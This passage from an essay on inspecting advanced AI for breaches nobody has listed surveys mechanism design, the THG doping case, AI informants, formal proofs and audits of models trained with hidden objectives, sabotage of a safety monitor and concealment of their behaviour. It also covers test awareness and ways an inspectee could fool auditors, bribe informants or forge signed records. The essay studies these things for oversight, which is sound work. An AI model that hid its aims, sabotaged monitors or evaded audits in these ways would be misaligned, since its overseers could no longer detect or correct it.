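The inspector could ask the inspectee whether there is anything else she should know. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, explain why such questions achieve little, using the example of a building site near a railway station. The statement that builders may or may not find an unexploded wartime bomb there is a tautology, so it carries no information, but it can make a buyer aware of a possible delay. A buyer who has never thought of bombs cannot ask about them in the tender. In an inspection, honest and dishonest inspectees would both answer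 "no" to the general question, and the honest ones could not prove that no unnamed breach exists.

If the inspectee voluntarily reveals a breach, the inspector should consider why. Heifetz and colleagues argue that when an opponent makes a player aware of something, the player should try to infer the opponent's plans from it rather than treat it as an accident. A superintelligence might reveal a minor breach to draw inspections away from a worse one.

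A rival is a more promising source because it can gain by revealing what the inspectee wants to hide. In a model of elections by Schipper and Woo, candidates compete by raising issues, and people vote as if they knew about all of them. According to Heifetz and colleagues, this result requires competition when voters are unaware of some issues, but not when they are merely uncertain.

### Paying people to share what they know

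Pram and Schipper design a procedure that rewards participants for making others aware of something. In an ordinary auction, participants may prefer to keep quiet. Suppose the highest bidder wins an object and pays the second-highest bid. Bidder 1 values the object at 2. Bidder 2 values it at 1, but would value it at 3 if she were aware of one of its features. If bidder 1 keeps quiet about the feature, he wins, pays 1 and gains 1. If he mentions it, she outbids him and he gains nothing.

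In Pram and Schipper's procedure, the participants first report to a mediator, who combines the reports and tells everyone which considerations have come up. The participants then elaborate by adding details about the new considerations without changing what they reported before. In one example, a builder gives costs for items a and b, and a competitor gives costs for b and c. The mediator tells both about all three items, and the first builder adds 16 for item c, which raises his total from 64 to 80. The procedure ends when nobody has anything to add. If the participants are honest, it takes at most three rounds.

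A participant also receives a reward if she alone was the first to report everything that the group ends up aware of. The reward equals the most she could lose by reporting it. In the auction, bidder 1 receives 1, which bidder 2 pays on top of the price of 2. Bidder 1 gains 1 whether or not he mentions the feature, so he has no reason to hide it, and the object goes to the person who values it most. If two participants report the same discovery at the same time, neither gets a reward, but if one of them had kept quiet, she would have had to help pay the other's reward.

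Pram and Schipper prove that honest reporting is the best choice at every stage, whatever the others do, as far as each participant can foresee. The outcome is efficient, meaning it has the highest total value to the participants given everything any of them knew. The designer can promise this without being able to list the possible outcomes.

The proof assumes that participants can make unlimited payments and value money the same way at every level of wealth. It also assumes that an outcome's value to one participant depends on the others' private information only through what they make her aware of. Participants can hide what they are aware of, but they cannot report a concept they lack. When they hear of something new, they must immediately understand how it affects them, which the 11th-century householder would not have done when looking at a sketch of an air conditioner.

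Some participants may also regret taking part. In one example, a participant who expected to pay nothing ends up worse off by 1 than if she had stayed away, because she must reward somebody else for a surprise. A participant who suspects this could happen may refuse to join. Pram and Schipper solve this problem for procurement by having the buyer pay all the rewards, so no seller can lose.

In an inspection, the inspector's side would naturally pay for the disclosure. U brings the inspectee 10 per period and does 20 in damage. If each period counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, these add up to 100 and 200 over time. If the inspector could stop U once she knew about it, a single payment of 120 for revealing it would leave both sides better off.

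But an inspectee that knew ten such breaches, and could use only one at a time, could sell all ten for 1,200, although they could do only 200 in damage. It would then have a reason to look for an eleventh. The efficient outcome may also differ from what the agreement requires, because the total value includes the inspectee's gain from a breach. If U gained the inspectee 30 and did 20 in damage, allowing it would be efficient.

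### An inspectee that chooses what to show

An inspector who has watched an inspectee for years may wrongly think she knows everything it can do. Deng and Li (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, study a principal who makes this mistake about an agent. She believes she has seen all its possible actions and offers the contract that would be best for her if she had. The agent foresees this and chooses which actions to show her. She can check results over time, so it has to be able to produce the results of every action it shows.

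In the earlier example, an action produces 100 at a cost of 25. A principal who knew this would pay 25 and keep 75. But if she cannot check costs, the agent can show her only this action and the option of doing nothing, and make the action appear to cost 100. If it then asks for just under 100, she accepts, and the agent gets nearly the whole surplus of 75. Carroll's robust contract would not protect her, because its guarantee relies on her knowing the true cost of an action. When the action appears to cost 100, the guarantee is zero.

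If she can check costs, the agent has to bear every cost it shows, but it can waste effort on purpose. Suppose it shows her that it can work half the time, producing 50 on average at a cost of 12.5, or full-time in a wasteful way, producing 100 at a cost of 43.75. She has to pay a quarter of the output to get half-time work and 62.5 per cent to get full-time work, so she keeps 37.5 either way. If she chooses full-time work, the agent earns 18.75, whereas it would have earned nothing if she had known about the efficient method.

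Deng and Li prove that an agent that chooses well can always get at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the largest possible surplus. Here that share is about 27.6. The principal may get an arbitrarily small part of the surplus, and she never does better than if she had known every action.

The agent in this model hides efficient methods, and the principal loses only money. But an inspector who judges an inspectee's abilities from its past behaviour can be manipulated in the same way. All the behaviour she checks is real, but the inspectee has chosen it to be consistent with her model.

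### The syringe that exposed THG

In sport, an informant gave drug testers the information they lacked. On 5 June 2003, an anonymous caller told the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) that Victor Conte of the Californian company BALCO was supplying athletes with a steroid that no test could detect. USADA received a syringe from the caller the next day and sent some of its contents to Don Catlin's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles.

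Laboratories identified steroids by the weight of their molecules. A chemist who alters a steroid's structure makes it undetectable until someone identifies it independently, the Los Angeles Times explained in *‘Intentional Doping of the Worst Sort’ Found Among U.S. Track Athletes*. The substance in the syringe was tetrahydrogestrinone, or THG. The chemical names given by Thevis, Geyer and colleagues in *Screening for Synthetic Steroids in Human Urine by LC-ESI-MS/MS* show that THG has the same skeleton as norbolethone, a steroid that was never on the market, but three double bonds instead of one and therefore four fewer hydrogen atoms. The standard preparation of samples also split THG's signal into about 25 small peaks, while other steroids produced a single sharp one. One sprinter passed 17 drug tests in four months while using THG and other banned drugs.

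Catlin's team took about a week to establish that the substance was not a stimulant, and had worked out its structure by mid-July. According to the Daily Bruin's *Head of UCLA lab discovers previously untraceable steroid* (2003), the team then made its own THG, confirmed that it matched the substance in the syringe, and tested hundreds of old urine samples. The samples that tested positive had passed the earlier tests. The Taipei Times (2003) reported that the team retested 350 samples from the US championships in June and 100 from random tests outside competition. The championships took place two weeks after the syringe arrived, when athletes had no reason to think that anyone could detect the drug. By 23 September, the laboratory had reported positive THG tests for five athletes. USADA and the laboratory did not share the method with other accredited laboratories until late October.

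The informant was a rival coach, Trevor Graham. Sports Illustrated's *Speed for Sale* (2004) cites a newspaper report that he acted because of a feud with Conte over money. Arab News' *I Sparked USA Drug Probe* (2004) reports that when Graham admitted his role in August 2004, he said he was "just a coach doing the right thing", though six of his own athletes had tested positive for doping. USADA banned him from the sport for life after he was convicted in 2008 of lying to federal investigators. A dishonest informant can therefore be useful if the inspector can check what he supplies.

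Several circumstances made this disclosure possible. The scheme needed chemists, coaches and athletes, so many people knew about it, and some of them were competitors. USADA had also encouraged people to come forward in confidence. Graham could send the drug itself, which allowed the laboratory to develop a test without knowing who had made the drug or how.

In the running example, whether the risk of exposure deters the inspectee depends on how many people know the secret. Suppose each of them has a 1 per cent chance per period of revealing U. If the inspector can punish only the current period's breach, the chance of exposure must reach 0.25 to deter the inspectee, which takes 29 people. If she keeps samples indefinitely, she can also punish old breaches by taking back the gain of 10 and adding the penalty of 30. A chance of about 0.032 is then enough, even with later penalties discounted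 by a factor of 0.9 per period, and this takes only four people. If the inspectee acts alone, the chance of exposure is zero.

The testers could partly conceive of THG. Catlin had found the steroid norbolethone in an athlete's sample in 2002, so they knew that secret steroids existed and lacked only the particular molecule. They could also look for a drug's effect. According to *In Vitro Androgen Bioassays as a Detection Method for Designer Androgens*, chemists could make an almost limitless number of unlisted steroids. A bioassay uses living cells to measure whether a substance acts like a male hormone. One confirmed that THG was potent, and scientists later used one to help find it in human urine. Such a test can detect many unknown steroids, but it would miss a drug that improves performance in some other way.

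### AI systems as informants

A superintelligent inspectee may need no human accomplices. The closest equivalent to a rival coach would be another AI system that is capable enough to think of the same breaches and that the inspector rewards for each one it reveals. She might not understand a description of a breach, so she should also ask for something she can check, such as a demonstration on an isolated computer or a test she can run on old records. Complete logs of what the inspectee received and sent would serve the same purpose as the stored urine samples.

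If the inspector paid for every report, the informant could invent breaches. Paying only for breaches she can confirm would prevent this, but the informant might then cause breaches itself, as the cobra breeders did. She could limit this risk by paying only for breaches that show up in logs from before the scheme began, but then she would learn nothing about a breach the inspectee had not yet used.

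The inspectee could also pay informants to keep quiet. If it gains 10 per period from U, it can offer a single informant up to 10 per period, worth 100 over time, so the inspector would have to offer more than 100. If five informants know about U, the inspectee has to pay all of them to keep quiet. It can then offer each only 2 per period on average, worth 20 over time, so a reward above 20 would persuade at least one to talk.

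This works only if the informants want the reward and do not share the inspectee's aims. Copies of the inspectee would know its methods best, but would probably share its aims too. A weaker or differently built system might be easier to trust, but would be less likely to have thought of U. The inspector could test informants on breaches she already knows about. If they report them, she learns that they are willing to report some breaches, but not whether they are holding back others that she could never catch them hiding.

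### Proofs of compliance

The inspector could require the inspectee to prove that a planned act is not a violation, instead of asking which violations exist. Each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a simple program can check the proof even if no human could have found it. This lets an inspector check the work of a more capable inspectee. Requiring a proof also shifts the burden to the inspectee, because the inspector can refuse any act that lacks a valid proof without having to say what might be wrong with it.

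In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a general scheme of this kind. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects on that world, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification within the model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objected that proofs are about symbols, and that models of the physical world are too approximate to give strong guarantees against most serious threats.

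Both the model and the specification used in a proof can omit what the inspector has not conceived. Suppose the inspectee proves that its program sends out at most 10 gigabytes a day, using a model of a computer with one network cable. Even a valid proof would not cover Yudkowsky's trick of using transistors as a radio, because the model leaves that out. An inspectee who wrote the model could deliberately omit whatever it planned to use, and an inspector who wrote it would omit whatever she had not thought of. The specification is also hard to write when the breach is persuasion, because no one has a mathematical definition that separates manipulating an official from giving him good advice.

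A proof covers more breaches if it assumes less. For example, a model could leave open how a signal might leave the building and assume only that any signal needs energy and that the walls absorb nearly all of it. A limit derived from these assumptions would apply even to transmitters that nobody has invented, just as material accountancy covers unknown ways of removing plutonium. But such proofs are harder to find, and the inspector would have to refuse some harmless acts because they have no such proof.

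She can also ask for a list of the assumptions the proof uses, such as how well the walls absorb signals, and check some of them herself by measurement. The list helps her find false assumptions, but she cannot use it to discover a kind of effect that the model has no terms for.

A proof should influence the inspector's decision to sign more when she thinks more of the danger comes from breaches that the model could describe. Suppose the probability of an unknown breach, u, is 0.2, and half of this comes from such breaches. A valid proof rules them out and lowers u to about 0.11, just below the threshold of 0.125, so she can sign. If only a quarter comes from such breaches, u falls only to about 0.16, and she should refuse even though the proof is correct.

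## What audits of AI models show about finding faults nobody listed

An inspector can examine the inspectee itself instead of relying on proofs or informants. AI companies already audit their models this way before release. Since 2025, researchers have also run experiments in which the auditors do not know what is wrong with the model. These experiments are probably the nearest thing to a test of inspection under unawareness.

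### Blind audits by people

Most of these experiments build on *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a secret aim to a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Developers often train such models with a second program, a reward model, which scores their answers. The researchers first trained their model on invented documents about errors in reward models, such as scoring recipes more highly if they contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of these errors and trained it to conceal this. The model also exploited errors it had only read about, so it seemed to have learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

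Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim or how it had acquired that aim. Three teams had the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill. But the training data contained documents about the errors the model exploited, which gave the three teams that had it a large advantage. An inspector would find no such documents if a superintelligence had worked out a breach for itself after training.

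The teams also knew the game was about hidden faults, so they had more reason to keep looking than an inspector who has seen nothing wrong for years.

### Automated auditors

People can play a game of finding a model's hidden aim only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can play it repeatedly. One agent could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. It found the hidden aim in 13 per cent of its attempts, and often stuck to its first idea. When the researchers ran many copies and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. If attempts with a 13 per cent success rate were independent, ten of them would include at least one success about 75 per cent of the time, but an inspector would still have to tell the right answer from the wrong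 ones.

A second agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model at once, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced. The agent also found behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 4 models that nobody had planted, such as a "spiritual bliss" state in which long conversations drift towards mystical themes. An audit can therefore find behaviour that nobody listed, but this behaviour was conspicuous and readers could describe it with concepts they already had.

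In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They trained 56 versions of one language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned their behaviour from examples and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every version not to admit to its behaviour. An AI investigator examined each version 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time, succeeding if any guess matched the planted behaviour.

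| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that writes texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that makes the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that fixes the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

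The three best tools used another AI model to write many varied prompts, so the investigator saw answers to questions it might not have thought of. Most of the improvement came from the versions trained on documents. For the hardest versions, which were trained on examples and given the stricter training against admitting their behaviour, the average success rate was 22 per cent, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. A 22 per cent detection rate is below the 25 per cent that deterrence requires in the running example, so the inspectee would still expect to gain about 1 from a breach. The test was also generous, because an inspector could hardly penalise an inspectee on the basis of ten different accusations.

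Investigators sometimes had the evidence but misinterpreted it. Some versions cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. A tool that breaks internal activity into recognisable features picked out features connected with the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigators then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. In another case, transcript summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic during a conversation, and investigators mistook this for flattery. Cheating on tests and growing enthusiasm are familiar ideas, so an investigator that lacked the relevant concept would presumably do worse.

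A list of suspicions can also narrow a search. The other auditing program in the table started from 106 standard instructions, many of them about high-stakes sabotage. Investigators who read its summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often as those without them. Half of the investigators with summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as self-preservation, which those without summaries almost never raised.

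### Why success shows less than failure

In these experiments, researchers could plant only faults that a human had already thought of, because they needed a description of each fault to train the model and to mark the auditors' guesses. An auditor that found a real fault nobody had planted would get no credit for it, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their base model's existing quirks complicate the scoring.

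If auditors miss many faults that humans thought of, they will probably miss even more that no human could think of, but finding every planted fault would not show that they could find an unconceived one. Planted faults may also be unusually easy to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small and readable part of a model, while a fault that arose in ordinary training might be spread more widely.

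The auditor's task is easier if she knows what kind of fault to look for. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but did not train them to evade audits. When the researchers asked one of these models to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, it made the monitor's detection functions return nothing. A human auditor had two hours to pick out the saboteurs from a group that also contained two harmless models. He knew he was looking for sabotage, and he classified all five models correctly.

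The auditor worked from about 2,100 transcripts per audit that an automated agent had produced and scored. The agent's report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually marked the incriminating conversations correctly, but the averages hid them because all five models often behaved erratically. Averaging over many periods can expose a steady small loss, as with the silent breach, but it can also hide a rare and serious act. The auditor found many of the incriminating transcripts by reading those with high scores for bizarre behaviour. This score suits an inspector who cannot name the breach she fears, because she only has to recognise that something is odd, but it would not help her find a breach that looks normal.

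### Auditees that know the rules

An inspectee that reports on itself for years can adapt to the way its inspector works. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a firm that reports one proportion in each of 12 rounds. In some rounds, an auditor compares the report with the true figure and objects if sampling error cannot explain the gap. When the figure is near one half, the auditor tolerates a gap of about 0.03 for a sample of 1,000 and about 0.10 for a sample of 100.

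The firm can mislead the auditor in five ways. It can report a figure that is two rounds old, add 0.05 to every figure, or report the highest of five estimates. A fourth way is to cut its sample from 1,000 to 100 when results are poor and add 0.05 while her tolerance is wide. If it knows the audit dates, it can also add 0.05 only in rounds without an audit. For three of these strategies, the table shows the average round in which she first objects, counting the first round as 0.

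| Audit policy | Adds 0.05 every time | Also cuts the sample | Adds 0.05 only between audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 5.0 | Never | Never |
| An audit every third round | 2.0 | Never | Never |
| Four random rounds, announced beforehand | 1.3 | Never | Never |
| Every third round, with a minimum sample of 500 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Never |
| Extra audits after a suspicious gap | 4.0 | Never | Never |

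The minimum sample rule defeats the fourth strategy because someone had thought of that trick. It would also penalise a firm whose sample was small for honest reasons. Secret audit dates are a more general remedy. When Burnat and Davidson kept the random dates secret, the audits caught two kinds of cheating firm in every run: one that added 0.05 in every round, after an average of 1.3 rounds, and one that guessed the dates, after an average of 2.1.

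Secrecy works against any false report of this figure that exceeds the auditor's tolerance, however the firm produces it. But in the simulation the auditor knows the true figure whenever she audits, so the audit is an outcome test with perfect measurement. The simulation does not cover breaches that leave the figure unchanged. Burnat and Davidson call their collection of strategies "neither an exhaustive strategy space nor an equilibrium solution". They also assign no payoffs, so their results cannot show which strategy a firm would prefer.

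### What outside reviewers add

Auditors can examine a system's safety case, which is the argument that it is safe and the supporting evidence, as well as the system itself. In a safety case published in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic understanding of its own situation, and that tests showed Gemini did not have both.

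*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months looking for gaps in the safety case. They found routes to severe harm that require no unusual stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over 460 million dollars. In both cases, a single change passed ordinary controls and caused the damage. A misaligned model with the right access might likewise need only one accepted change to cause severe harm.

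The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which is losses above a billion dollars or at least a hundred deaths. Both were accidents, so they show that ordinary oversight can fail, but not how often it would miss a deliberate act.

The reviewers also describe harm in two stages. A model could weaken a company's safety systems, or employees could come to rely on the model too much, and a later model could exploit the weakness. They add that the safety case doesn't make clear whether it covers a human misusing a model that has aims of its own. DeepMind may have considered some of these routes without publishing them, and the reviewers had little contact with the company during the review.

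Each reviewer read the safety case alone before the group discussed it, to avoid groupthink. If each of the six independently had a 30 per cent chance of thinking of a particular route to harm, the chance that at least one would think of it is about 88 per cent. Outside review is therefore valuable against omissions like the ones above, which anyone who remembered the CrowdStrike failure could have noticed. But if no human can think of the route, adding reviewers does not help.

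A reassuring review may also depend on the inspectee being weak. One of the eight main claims about misalignment in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is that its threat modelling is sufficient, which amounts to claiming that no important route to harm is missing. In their October review for METR, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or training, and that reason would not apply to a superintelligence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

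Some of the evidence in these reviews is not public. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that there were redactions. Withholding evidence may be justified, but it prevents other reviewers from noticing what the first group missed.

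Some of the DeepMind reviewers have since proposed that decision makers keep a register of what they do not understand about a system and whether it matters (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*). The team tried the method on two scenarios but has not yet tested whether it measures a real decision maker's understanding. The register could include a placeholder for breaches nobody has thought of, which would at least stop a decision maker from treating a long list as complete.

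### Reading a model's internal activity

Most of these audits rely on how a model behaves when tested, and the model may notice the test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, write that models now distinguish more often between tests and real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. An auditor can also read what a model writes while reasoning, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic expects the written reasoning to become less informative because more capable models do more of their reasoning without putting it into words.

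The remaining option is to read the model's activations, the lists of numbers through which it processes words. With many tools for this, the inspector must specify in advance what to look for, such as signs of dishonesty, and so must already have the concept. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a method without this requirement. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The two are trained together, and a description is judged by how well it allows the activation to be reconstructed, so nobody has to tell the first model which subjects to look for.

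This could help an inspector who does not know what to ask. If an inspectee plans a breach, its activations must carry some information about the plan, even if it never writes the plan down. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports a simple case in which, on 26 per cent of the problems in a coding benchmark, the method's descriptions indicated that the model had noticed it was being evaluated.

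But the inspector still has to understand the description. Suppose a machine could translate an engineer's thoughts about an air conditioner for Yudkowsky's 11th-century householder. He might read that a fluid boils in one pipe and condenses in another without seeing how this cools a house. If a plan uses a concept with no word in any human language, the description can only approximate it with words for other things.

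If the translation included the engineer's purpose, he would understand it more easily than the method. Similarly, an inspector might read that the inspectee intends to hide something from her, and stop the act without understanding how it works. She could also check how badly the reconstruction fails. If no description can reproduce an activation, it may contain something that words leave out, though the failure may also come from noise or a poor translator. Either sign would justify an investigation, but she still wouldn't know what the breach was.

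According to the same blog post, the descriptions sometimes contain false claims and vary with the part of the model the researchers examine, so an auditor should confirm them by other means. Its writer also worries that developers might reward models for harmless-looking descriptions, which could teach a model to satisfy whoever reads them while keeping its aims.

Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, so the team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Translating activations into text is proving practical, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team also uses interpretability to find out why models misbehaved, including in attacks on real computer systems, but these investigations start after someone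 has noticed the damage.

### Inspection equipment that relies on cryptography

Inspectors can use cryptography to protect their measurements, but an inspectee might break it with a method nobody else has thought of. A camera at a nuclear site or a gateway device on a data centre's cables can sign its records digitally, so the inspector can tell whether someone has altered them. If the inspectee can forge the signature, it can replace a record of a breach with a record of compliance, and the false record will pass every check. Outcome tests that rely on remote instruments would then fail too, because the inspector would no longer be reading her own measurements.

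She can reduce this risk by requiring two signatures based on different mathematical problems. If she thinks the inspectee has a 5 per cent chance of being able to forge each one, and the chances are independent, the chance that it can forge both is 0.25 per cent. But a superintelligence that can solve one hard problem is more likely to be able to solve another. If it could forge the second signature half of the time when it could forge the first, the chance would be 2.5 per cent. The inspector should also regularly collect and keep her own copies of the records, so that the inspectee could not rewrite old ones if it later learned to forge signatures.

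Some authentication methods do not depend on any problem being hard to solve. The inspector can load a camera with secret random numbers before installing it, and the camera uses each number for only one message. She can then make the chance of a successful forgery as small as she likes, however much computing power the inspectee has. But anyone who knows the numbers can also forge messages, so the inspectee would have to trust her not to invent a violation. The numbers are also stored in a device on the inspectee's premises, and she would have to think of all the ways the inspectee might read them.
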